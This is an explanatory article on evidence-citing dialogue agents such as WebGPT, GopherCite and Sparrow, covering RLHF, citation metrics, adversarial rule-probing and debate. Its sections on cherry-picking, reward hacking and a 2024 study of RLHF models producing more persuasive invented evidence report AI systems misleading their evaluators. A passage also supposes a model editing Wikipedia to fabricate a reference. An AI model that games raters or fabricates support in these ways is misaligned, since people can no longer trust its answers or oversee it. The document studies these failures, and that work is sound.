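# Dialogue agents that cite their sources: factual reliability and rule-following under adversarial probing

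## What evidence-citing dialogue agents are and how they are trained

A dialogue agent is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's agents run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned from very large collections of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The model composes an answer by making these predictions one after another. An evidence-citing agent also shows a source with its factual claims, either a link to a web page or a passage quoted from one.

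Four research systems established the basic approach between December 2021 and September 2022. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that browses the web and collects references for its answers. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a conversational model that Google trained to look up its own claims. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, built GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), and Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). WebGPT and GopherCite answer single questions, while LaMDA and Sparrow can take follow-ups.

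| System | Developer and date | Largest model | How it searches | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | OpenAI, December 2021 | 175 billion parameters | Browses pages found through Bing | Extracts it collected while browsing |
| LaMDA | Google, January 2022 | 137 billion | Sends queries to a set of tools, including a search system | Web addresses |
| GopherCite | DeepMind, March 2022 | 280 billion | Passes the user's question to Google Search | A word-for-word quotation |
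| Sparrow | DeepMind, September 2022 | 70 billion | Writes its own query for Google Search | A fragment of a page, up to 500 characters |

### Why a fluent answer is hard to check

A language model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, and their style doesn't show which are false. When one of LaMDA's developers asked it about Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures, the model's first draft praised them and added that she was one of the artists who inspired Miró. But Miró worked from 1918 to the late 1960s, as Thoppilan and colleagues point out, and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The claim sounds well informed, so a reader who didn't know those dates would have no reason to doubt it.

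Looking things up is slow, and it often takes expertise to know what to look for. Even experts find it difficult to verify Sparrow's answers, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), a plain-language account of the project. A cited passage makes checking easier because the reader only has to judge whether it supports the claim, though this is useful only if the passage itself is reliable.

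### Fetching the source

Facts such as a tennis player's age keep changing after a model's training ends. Retrieval addresses this by fetching documents when a question arrives and adding their text to the model's input, so the model can use it when writing its answer.

WebGPT uses a text-only browser, issuing commands to search, click a link, scroll, or quote an extract. When it stops browsing, it receives the question and its collected extracts, and writes an answer from them. LaMDA drafts an answer, sends out queries about the draft, and revises it. In the Gascoigne example, the revision replaced a mention of Miró with a fact from a gallery's website and included the address. Sparrow works from a single fragment of one page at a time.

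GopherCite has the strictest quoting. While the model is producing a quotation, the software can restrict it to words that continue an exact passage in a retrieved document, so it cannot make the quotation up. It can still get the claim wrong, because the claim comes first. In the notation of Menick and colleagues, with *c* for the retrieved documents:

P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*)

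The model picks a quotation to go with an answer it has already given. Menick and colleagues say their method does not guarantee that the model gave the answer because of that quotation.

### Learning from raters

Three of the four systems use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach the model to choose good passages and stick to them, which retrieval alone does not do. RLHF trains a model to get high scores from a second model that predicts human judgements.

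The developers begin with an ordinary language model and teach it the format. OpenAI did this with about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser to answer questions. DeepMind instead had its Gopher model generate tens of thousands of candidate answers with quotations, and trained GopherCite on those that people judged good.

Next, raters, who are paid to judge a model's answers, see two or more answers to the same question with their evidence and say which is better. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 such comparisons for WebGPT, which took around ten minutes each. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors supplied about half the data, so "human feedback" can reflect the preferences of very few people. For GopherCite, DeepMind took its training data only from raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test cases.

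From the comparisons the developers train a reward model, which takes in a question and an answer with its evidence and returns a single number, *r*. In WebGPT the numbers have a definite meaning. For two answers A and B,

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means that A wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. GopherCite's reward model receives the quotation without the rest of the document, as the raters did, so neither the raters nor the model can detect when the omitted text would show that a quotation is misleading.

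Developers can use the reward model in two ways. The first is reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores the agent's answers and an algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the agent tends to learn answers that the reward model scores too highly, or to answer everything in one style. Developers therefore reduce the score by a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as.

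Reranking, or best-of-*n*, samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score. WebGPT sampled 4, 16 or 64. This method doesn't change the agent's parameters, so it needs no further training, but it requires computing *n* answers to every question. Sparrow usually samples eight answers, four without search and four that each use a different search result, so choosing the best answer also determines whether to show evidence. GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" when its best answer scores below a threshold.

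Once the agent improves, the developers collect new comparisons and repeat the process. Unlike the other three agents, LaMDA was trained without reinforcement learning. Google's crowdworkers researched and rewrote its claims, and the model was trained to imitate their rewrites. Trained classifiers then filtered and ranked its candidate answers.

"Deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long cited reports, are descended from these systems. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) traces the class to an OpenAI product of 2025 and lists versions from Google, Perplexity and Moonshot AI. The training loop is much the same, but the rater is not always a person. *O-Researcher* (2026), for instance, describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback, with a reward for report quality, tool use and correct formatting.

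### Three uses of one source

The same web page can be used in three ways, and their effects are easy to confuse. The agent reads the page before answering, which may improve the answer. A rater sees the page while judging the answer, which may improve the judgement and, through the reward model, the next version of the agent. An end user sees the page beside the finished answer, which may help them decide whether to believe it.

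A dialogue agent can read sources without showing them to the reader, as when OpenAI removed the references from WebGPT's answers before judges compared them with answers from the discussion site Reddit. An agent can also answer from memory and have citations added afterwards. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) compared this method with answering from retrieved passages, using a 2023 version of ChatGPT and a set of ambiguous factual questions. Both methods produced answers with citations, and an automatic checker tested whether those citations fully backed each sentence. When the model was given five retrieved passages, its answers contained on average 40.4% of the expected short answers, and 73.6% of its sentences were fully backed. When it answered from memory and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to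 each sentence, its answers contained 38.3% of the expected short answers, but only 26.7% of its sentences were fully backed.

So an experiment in which retrieval improves accuracy doesn't show that raters judge answers better when they can see sources. Even if raters do, users may not, because they aren't paid to spend ten minutes on an answer.

### Supported, plausible, true

GopherCite's raters judged whether each reply was plausible and whether it was supported. A plausible reply was a reasonable one in a conversation, on topic and coherent. A supported reply came with enough evidence to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Sparrow's raters answered nearly the same questions. Neither question required raters to check whether the answer was correct about the world, regardless of what the cited source said.

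An invented case shows how these come apart. Someone asks when the lighthouse at Pellow Point was first lit. The agent answers "1871" and quotes a tourist website: "The Pellow light first shone in 1871." The harbour's own log has 1874, and the website is wrong. The answer is plausible and supported, and it is false. Now suppose that the agent answers "1874" and quotes a sentence about the height of the tower. That answer is plausible and true, but unsupported. (Had the agent replied with the height itself, the reply would have been supported but not plausible, since nobody asked.)

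Whether an answer counts as "supported" also depends a little on what the raters already know. Menick and colleagues told raters to mark an answer as not supported if they happened to know it was false. A rater who grew up at Pellow Point would reject "1871", but almost anyone else would accept it. The label therefore excludes only the falsehoods that the rater recognises. OpenAI instead counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge.

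*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures for longer answers with several citations, and later work has widely adopted them. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that its citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the claim they are attached to. In practice, Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim and expect a citation for every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic".

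For example, an agent might give a three-sentence answer about the same lighthouse. The first sentence gives the date as 1871 and cites the tourist website, which gives the same date. The second gives the tower's height and the year it was automated, and cites one page for each. The third names the last keeper and cites a page that doesn't mention keepers. Recall is 67%, because the citations fully support two of the three sentences. Precision is 75%, because three of the four citations count, all but the one for the keeper. Both pages cited in the second sentence count because they fully support it together, though neither does alone. An agent could raise recall by citing every page on the internet after each sentence, but the irrelevant citations would lower its precision. The 1871 date is wrong, but this lowers neither score because the cited website agrees with it.

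Papers tend to share names for citation metrics but define them differently. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which covers the training of deep research agents, a language model judges precision by whether a cited snippet supports "some key points" of the statement. A page that supports half a sentence would pass that test, whereas Liu and colleagues count it only if other citations support the other half. Precision figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines precision.

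### Rules and adversarial probing

Developers want an agent to be accurate, and they may also want it to follow rules, such as Sparrow's "Do not offer financial advice". An agent that behaves well with polite users may still break a rule under pressure. Adversarial probing tests for this by having a person try to make the agent break a stated rule in conversation. For Sparrow, the tester saw one rule, tried to get the agent to break it, and then judged whether it had. The violation rate is the share of these conversations in which the agent is judged to have broken the targeted rule. This rate depends on the testers' skill and persistence, and it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter a violation.

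Probing also produces training data. From the testers' verdicts Glaese and colleagues trained a rule reward model, which estimates the probability that an agent has kept a given rule. When Sparrow reranks its eight candidate answers, it combines that estimate with the preference score *r*:

score = [e^r / (e^r + e^r̄)] × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r̄ is the average preference score and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the answer keeps rule *i*. The left-hand factor is one half for an answer of average appeal and rises towards one for an answer that raters would like. The right-hand factor is a geometric mean, so when there are many rules, a low probability on one of them has a limited effect. With the 23 rules used in Sparrow's training, an answer with an estimated 1% chance of keeping one rule and a 100% chance of keeping the rest retains about 82% of its score. One extra point of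 preference would more than make up the loss. A well-liked answer can therefore win even when the rule model estimates that it almost certainly breaks a rule.

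## Why showing sources could help raters, and why it could mislead them

OpenAI made WebGPT collect references so that people could judge its answers more easily. The argument for this is simple, and most of its premises can be tested. Developers of such systems also gave reasons why showing sources might fail.

### The case for citing

Nakano and colleagues expect raters who see references to make fewer mistakes, because comparing a claim with a passage is easier than researching the claim. They also expect raters to disagree less, because developers can write an unambiguous procedure for judging whether a passage supports a claim but would struggle to write one for judging whether the claim is true. A reward model needs fewer comparisons when raters don't contradict each other. References also make the agent easier to inspect, since a developer can replay WebGPT's searches and a user can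 open the pages it cites.

The argument resembles an idea from computer science. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compared training on human judgements to problems of this kind. If *H* is the judge, *q* the question and *x* whatever the model shows, then training searches for

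an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = "accept"

Including a quotation in the response *x* makes the rater's work easier. But a rater can wrongly accept a quotation, whereas anyone can check two proposed factors of a number conclusively by multiplying them. The search will find an *x* that the rater accepts, even if the rater should reject it.

Researchers can test whether sources make raters more accurate by taking answers they have already fact-checked, showing the sources to only half of the raters, and counting each group's mistakes. The same experiment would show whether sources make raters agree more often. WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, but Nakano and colleagues give no figure for ratings made without references, so we can't tell whether references raised agreement. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the raters were accurate,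 because every rater who saw the tourist website in the Pellow Point example might accept the false date of 1871.

The case for citing sources also depends on supported answers being mostly true. Raters can't establish this by judging whether a source supports an answer, so someone has to fact-check a sample of the answers they accept.

### Quotations that convince

Training rewards GopherCite for quotations that convince its raters, whether or not those quotations are fair. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives their model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

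Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate it. The quotation may be genuine, so forcing the model to quote exactly doesn't prevent this. The rater would have to know about the other studies to notice the problem, and sources are supposed to spare raters that kind of research. The same problem arises when people disagree about a question and the agent quotes only one side, or presents a majority opinion as fact.

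Nakano and colleagues saw "early signs" of cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. They chose ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened, and the affirming one was why the government faked it. All three sizes of WebGPT gave inaccurate answers more often when the question was affirming. However, the models refuted the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the largest did so most. The researchers drew no firm conclusion from only 60 questions. Another explanation, besides cherry-picking, is that a search for why the government faked the landing tends to return pages by people who think it did.

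*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) offers more direct evidence, from models that answered multiple-choice questions about a passage and argued for their choices. The models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but human evaluators found the evidence invented after RLHF more convincing. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and a model might switch from defending one choice to defending another. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot. The models also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support wrong answers, which caused trouble even for evaluators who checked the passage. Exact quoting would have prevented the invented evidence but not the misleading fragments. These observations come from reading individual arguments, so they don't show how often each fault occurs.

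*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, classifies this behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model learns to please its evaluators instead of doing the task.

### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an agent gives 100 answers, of which 70 are true. Without sources, a rater accepts 90% of the true answers and 60% of the false ones. With sources, the rater accepts 85% of the true answers and 25% of the false ones. The agent then learns in training to choose quotations that get 60% of the false answers accepted again. Half answers in the table are averages.

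| What the rater sees | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Total accepted | Share of accepted answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 63 | 18 | 81 | 78% |
| Sources, before further training | 59.5 | 7.5 | 67 | 89% |
| Sources, after training finds convincing quotations | 59.5 | 18 | 77.5 | 77% |

If *t* is the share of answers that are true, and the rater accepts a share *a* of the true answers and *b* of the false ones, then

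share of accepted answers that are true = *ta* / (*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*)

For a fixed *t*, the result depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Sources raise this ratio from 1.5 to 3.4, and training lowers it to about 1.4. The benefit disappears once the rater accepts about 57% of the false answers, slightly below the 60% they accepted without sources.

A developer who tracked only the raters' verdicts would think that training had worked, because acceptances rose from 67 to 77.5 per 100 answers. A real improvement could produce the same rise. If the rater still accepted 85% of true answers and 25% of false ones, but the agent now gave 87.5 true answers per 100, acceptances would also total 77.5, and 96% of the accepted answers would be true. The developer couldn't tell from the acceptance rate whether that share was 96% or 77%.

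### Bad sources and missing ones

A fair quotation can still come from an unreliable page. GopherCite used whatever Google Search returned. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved sites would solve this, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every subject. WebGPT's raters judged whether references were trustworthy, so the researchers had to make difficult decisions about what counts as trustworthy. They report that WebGPT picked up little of this nuance. For example, it told one questioner that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

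An agent that could write to the web might create its own source. Nakano and colleagues give the example of a model editing Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference, and warn that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model did it by chance. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT because its browser could only send searches and follow existing links.

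Other true claims have no short quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Unless someone has written that sentence, supporting it means listing the occupations of every president. They also give a statistical example, that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". Anyone with the articles could check this by counting, but no single passage would prove it. Sparrow has the same difficulty because it shows one fragment at a time. Glaese and colleagues accept that their standard for correctness rules out some true statements, because it requires each claim to be supported by a trustworthy source or common sense.

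Requiring a quoted source can favour a false answer over a true one. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The true answer is harder to support with a quote, because few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. GopherCite did poorly on the truthfulness benchmark that contains this question, even though raters judged many of its answers supported and plausible. If raters mark true answers as unsupported because they lack a quotable source, the reward model learns to give such answers low scores, and the agent learns to avoid them.

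### Looking authoritative

Citations also affect the end user. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but they warned that its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. People already tend to trust automated systems too much, which psychologists call automation bias. If an agent makes half as many errors but readers believe twice as large a share of them, readers end up with as many false beliefs as before.

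The risk of misleading raters is greatest on questions unlike those in training. WebGPT can make more mistakes than people do on such questions, but its citations look much the same as they do on other questions.

Sources can also have too little influence. Glaese and colleagues point to research showing that people with strong beliefs often keep them despite compelling evidence against them. A citation could make an undecided reader too trusting but fail to change the mind of a reader who is already sure of something false. Either effect could also distort ratings, because raters have beliefs of their own.

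### A second model that cites the other side

Both Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues suggest debate as a remedy for cherry-picking, though neither team built it into its system. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents receive a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. One agent's win is the other's loss. Where a single agent only needs an *x* that the judge accepts, a debater needs

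an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = "accept" for every reply *y*

In the Pellow Point case, the opponent could reply to the tourist website by quoting the harbour log. The rater would then know that the sources conflict, and the first agent would have to explain why the rater should prefer the website. An agent that expects this reply does better to answer "1874" from the start. If training succeeds, the agent learns to give answers that would hold up in a debate, so no debate is needed when a user asks a question.

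All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments to answer. They are optimistic because a liar has to defend every statement, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested a small version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the picture, but the judge, an image classifier, could not. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total, one at a time. They could choose pixels but not fake them, just as GopherCite can choose a quotation but not invent one. From six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 74.4% of games, and 88.9% if the dishonest one had to name its digit in advance. So selective evidence did less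 harm when an opponent could answer it, at least with a machine as judge.

The liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that the programs could reveal only pixels containing part of the digit, so the honest program could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have had a line. An agent that must find a quotation to support a negative claim has the same problem.

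Debate in words can do better here. The claim about presidents stands if the opponent, who is motivated to find a counterexample, fails to name one. Statistical claims take longer. An agent could state how many plant articles contain "foam" in the whole collection and in each half of it. The opponent would say which half's count is wrong, the agent would divide that half and give new counts, and they would repeat this until they reached one article that the judge could read. For 100,000 articles this takes about 17 divisions, and the judge has to understand how each half is defined.

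Irving and colleagues also list ways debate could fail. A judge who already believes a falsehood may reject a sound rebuttal, and some arguments may use concepts the judge can't follow. A debate pursues a single line of argument, which suits a claim with one decisive flaw, but many judgements rest on numerous weak clues. An agent could summarise these clues and let its opponent challenge the summary, but it isn't clear that this would give the right answer in general.

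Whether an opponent helps raters also depends on what it is asked to do. In Irving and colleagues' game, both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. Menick and colleagues describe an opponent that selects evidence against the claim. If the claim is true, that opponent has a reason to cherry-pick too, and a rater who sees one quotation on each side may conclude that a settled question is open.

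Researchers have begun to test debate on people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for example, human debaters quoted evidence to judges who had limited access to the source. Glaese and colleagues had described the earliest results, from single-step debates, as mixed.

Debate still trains models to be convincing, and it relies on the opponent to expose false claims. If one debater is much stronger, it may make false claims that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues would use the same model on both sides to keep the debaters evenly matched. But two copies of a model are likely to miss the same things, and if neither finds the harbour log, the rater will still accept 1871.

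## What training studies of question-answering systems found

LaMDA, WebGPT and GopherCite appeared in 2021 and 2022, and their models are far weaker than those in use in 2026. Their scores are therefore little guide to how often a current agent is right. The studies are still useful because their developers described what the raters saw, how they judged it, and what the agents learned from those judgements. DeepMind also scored one set of GopherCite's answers both for whether their sources supported them and for whether they were true, so we can measure the gap between the two.

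### LaMDA's links

Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA to look up its claims, using about 4,000 conversations in which crowdworkers corrected its replies and added a web address when the information came from the open web. They then tested the finished model by having it reply to 784 turns from existing conversations, and three crowdworkers judged each reply.

Their main measure was groundedness. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, this is the share whose claims an authoritative source can support. LaMDA scored 73.2%, so about one in four of these replies contained a claim that crowdworkers could not trace to a known source. Crowdworkers could use any known source, even one LaMDA had not linked, so groundedness is closer to "true" than GopherCite's "supported" is, although Thoppilan and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

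LaMDA gave a web address in 65% of the replies that needed one. The researchers call this citation accuracy, but it doesn't measure how well the cited page supports the claim.

Learning to search accounts for only part of LaMDA's groundedness, since training on quality and safety ratings, without search, had already raised it well above the pretrained model's. Crowdworkers with search tools still did much better than LaMDA. Readers given only a link have to find the relevant sentence on the page themselves, so WebGPT and GopherCite showed the passage itself.

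### WebGPT's browser

WebGPT works one command at a time. Before each command, the model receives a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and its past actions. It has no other memory. It can search, follow links, scroll, find a phrase on the page, quote text, go back, or stop and write its answer. In the main tests, it could take up to 100 actions per question. To stop the model from copying an existing answer, the software blocked Reddit, Quora and any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

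Over 90% of the 6,000 recorded demonstrations and 98% of the 21,500 comparisons used questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors spent about 15 minutes recording each demonstration.

Comparing two answers also took a long time. In the full procedure, raters judged how trustworthy each source was, marked how well the references supported each claim, and then said which answer was more useful overall. Nakano and colleagues asked raters to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information. But for most of the project, the researchers required the detailed steps in only a tenth of comparisons, and they trained the reward model only on the overall verdict. We therefore don't know how carefully raters checked the references in a typical comparison.

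With the largest version of WebGPT, raters preferred answers chosen by best-of-64 reranking to single answers 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning had a smaller effect, with raters preferring the model's single answers after this training to those from before it 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little over reranking alone, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their main tests.

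The reward model's scale shows how large the benefit of reranking was. A 68% preference corresponds to a lead of

ln(0.68 / 0.32) ≈ 0.75 points

Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the model's score by only about 0.13 points. If that trend had continued, matching the gain from reranking would have taken nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations.

Nakano and colleagues then compared the best-of-64 model's answers with those of the human demonstrators. Raters preferred the model's answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. The researchers would expect a model that only imitated the demonstrators to reach about 50%, so they credit human feedback for the difference. They add that imitation alone might slightly exceed 50%, because a model can be less erratic than the people it copies.

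Contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers removed WebGPT's references for this test, since Reddit answers rarely include any, and hired new contractors, who received much shorter instructions and had to check doubtful claims with a search engine. The comparison was also limited because WebGPT's style still differed from that of Reddit users, many questions on the forum attract only a few low-effort answers, and the contractors could not open links in the Reddit answers. Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% figure more meaningful.

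Neither figure measures how much the references helped the raters. That would require comparison with a second agent trained on the judgements of raters who saw no references, and OpenAI's experiments don't include one. The researchers also didn't directly measure how often WebGPT made things up, because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot. They believe it did so less often than GPT-3, and that its remaining errors mostly came from paraphrasing or combining sources badly.

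### GopherCite's quotations

GopherCite writes its claim, a document title and a quotation as one string of text, with fixed punctuation around each part. In one example, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence about the cartoon's teenagers and their talking dog. The software uses the punctuation to detect where the quotation starts, then restricts the model to the exact words of a retrieved page. After brief training on good examples, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without this restriction, which prevents the remaining misquotations.

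DeepMind trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers, all judged by the raters it had selected for agreeing with its researchers. The model was trained to predict which answer a rater would prefer and whether an answer was both supported and plausible. DeepMind repeated the cycle of rating and retraining six times, four for short factual answers and two for longer explanations.

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on two small sets of questions. The first came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. They removed any question whose wording, answer or source page also appeared in the training data, which left 307 questions, 115 of which had ratings for every system being compared. For the second set, they kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link and was neither very long nor very short, which left 121. They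 acknowledge that this filter favours clear questions that a source can answer, so GopherCite would probably do worse on ELI5 as a whole.

The table gives the percentage of answers that a majority of raters judged both supported and plausible.

| Answer and evidence | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human answer with the Wikipedia passage chosen by a person | 83.5% | – |
| The same answer with the most similar sentence from the page | 51.3% | – |
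| The same answer with a random sentence from the page | 3.5% | – |
| FiD-DPR, a leading earlier system | 58.3% | – |
| Gopher without further training, with evidence matched afterwards | – | 42.1% |
| GopherCite trained on good examples, single answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| GopherCite with reinforcement learning, single answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| GopherCite trained on good examples, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
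| GopherCite with reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The first three rows use the same human answers, but the score falls from 83.5% to 3.5% when a random sentence replaces the chosen passage. So raters did look at the evidence, and they rejected correct answers that came without support. The score therefore can't be used to estimate accuracy.

GopherCite's best results were 80% on Natural Questions and 67% on ELI5. With so few questions the uncertainty is considerable. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions, the 90% confidence interval is

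*p* ± 1.645 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which gives 80% ± 6 points and 67% ± 7 points. On Natural Questions the interval includes the human score of 83.5%. Both results may also be slightly flattering, because the researchers chose how many answers to sample by seeing which number did best in these ratings.

As with WebGPT, most of the improvement came from choosing among many answers. On Natural Questions, reranking raised the score of the model trained on good examples from 50% to 80%. Reinforcement learning helped when the model gave a single answer, but reduced the score when combined with reranking. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the 64 answers too similar, so there were fewer distinct answers to choose from. They also used more ELI5 questions than Natural Questions during reinforcement learning, which may explain why it worked well with reranking on ELI5.

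Some failures show that "supported" and "plausible" are separate requirements. When someone asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that contained the same claim. Raters judged the reply supported but not plausible, since it explains nothing. GopherCite also gave a full date for a rugby match described in a poem, a reply that was plausible but unsupported because the lines it quoted contain no date.

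Raters also preferred GopherCite's answers to human answers 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions, and to the top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time on ELI5. The ELI5 figure is not directly comparable with WebGPT's 69%, because GopherCite faced only Reddit answers that contained links, which tend to be better than average, and different raters judged it under different instructions. One rater found it hard to choose because the two answers often gave much the same information in different words.

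### Declining to answer

GopherCite replies "I don't know" when its answer's reward score falls below a threshold, so raising the threshold makes it decline more questions. When it declined about 30% of questions, the share of its remaining answers that were supported and plausible rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. The reward score was a better basis for choosing which questions to decline than the probability the language model assigned to its answer.

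Declining to answer withholds good answers as well as bad ones. By rough calculation, GopherCite gave about 92 good answers and 23 bad ones on Natural Questions when it attempted all 115 questions. At 70% coverage, it attempted about 80, giving 72 good answers and 8 bad ones. It therefore withheld 15 bad answers and 20 good ones, whereas declining the same number at random would have withheld about 7 bad answers and 28 good ones. On ELI5, it withheld more bad answers than good ones, about 23 compared with 13.

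The 90% figure is higher than the human score of 83.5%, but the human answers covered every question. People who could skip the hardest third would probably score higher too, and Menick and colleagues left that comparison for later work.

The threshold may not make GopherCite more truthful. The reward model was trained on ratings from people who judged the evidence they were shown, so it should give a high score to a false answer that those people would find convincing. The threshold will probably filter out answers with weak quotations, but not false answers with good quotations.

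### Supported answers that were false

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. A language model learns to predict what people write, so it can learn to repeat their misconceptions, and a model that predicts text better may repeat them more often. In the GPT-3 family, the smallest model gave true answers to 37% of the questions and the largest to 20%. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

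The test applies a strict standard of literal truth about the real world. An answer counts as true if it makes no false statement, so "No comment" passes. To stop a model from doing well by saying nothing, Lin and colleagues also score whether each answer is informative. The most useful figure is the share of answers that are both true and informative.

| Who answered | True | Informative | True and informative |
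|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, standard prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| WebGPT, best of 64 | 75% | – | 54% |
| Gopher, standard prompt | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | – | 87% |

DeepMind had people rate GopherCite's answers to these questions in two ways. When raters saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether it was supported and plausible, 59.3% of the answers passed. When they saw the answer without the quotation, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was true, 22.4% passed.

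Menick and colleagues don't say how many answers passed both tests, but the totals set a limit. Out of 1,000 answers, 593 would be supported and plausible and 224 would be true. Even if all 224 true answers were among the 593, then

share of supported and plausible answers that were true ≤ 224 / 593 ≈ 38%

So at least 62% of the answers that convinced the raters were false, or 369 of the 1,000. The real share is probably higher, because this minimum assumes that raters accepted every true answer, even those with poor quotations. But the calculation takes both sets of ratings at face value, so raters' mistakes in either test would change the result.

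The 38% limit applies only to questions chosen because people often get them wrong. DeepMind didn't run the same double rating on Natural Questions, where common misconceptions matter less and the gap is presumably smaller.

Raters marked some false answers as supported and plausible. One was the Red Bull answer, "wings", which GopherCite backed with the company's slogan. Another was "burn them", GopherCite's answer to a question about what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books. It quoted a summary of Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*, whose hero works as a fireman burning banned books and the homes of people who hide them.

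Red Bull does use that slogan, and the firemen in the novel do burn houses. The answers are false because they omit the context and so present advertising and fiction as fact. A better list of trusted sites would therefore not have prevented either mistake. In the Pellow Point example, by contrast, the tourist website itself gives the wrong date.

The raters' comments suggest that they accepted these claims knowing they were not literally true, although the instructions told them to reject any answer they knew to be false. Menick and colleagues report that their training data didn't cover cases like these, so their quality checks never revealed that raters were reading the instructions differently than intended. Clearer instructions could fix part of the problem, but GopherCite would still need a page to quote, and some true answers don't have one. It could do well when a suitable page existed.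 For example, when asked what percentage of the brain people use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the 10% myth.

GopherCite was also less truthful than Gopher, the model it started from, because it almost never avoided a question. Its answers were true 22.4% of the time, against 31.0% for Gopher. About 10% of Gopher's answers were true but uninformative, compared with 0.2% of GopherCite's. The share that were both true and informative rose only from 21.2% to 22.2%, and the researchers claim no improvement in truthfulness. Letting GopherCite say "I don't know" would have raised its share of true answers, since the benchmark counts that reply as true, but it could not have raised the share that were also informative.

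### Why WebGPT improved and GopherCite barely did

WebGPT scored 54%, far above the 21% that GPT-3 reached with its better prompt. With that prompt, GPT-3 responded "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always gave an answer.

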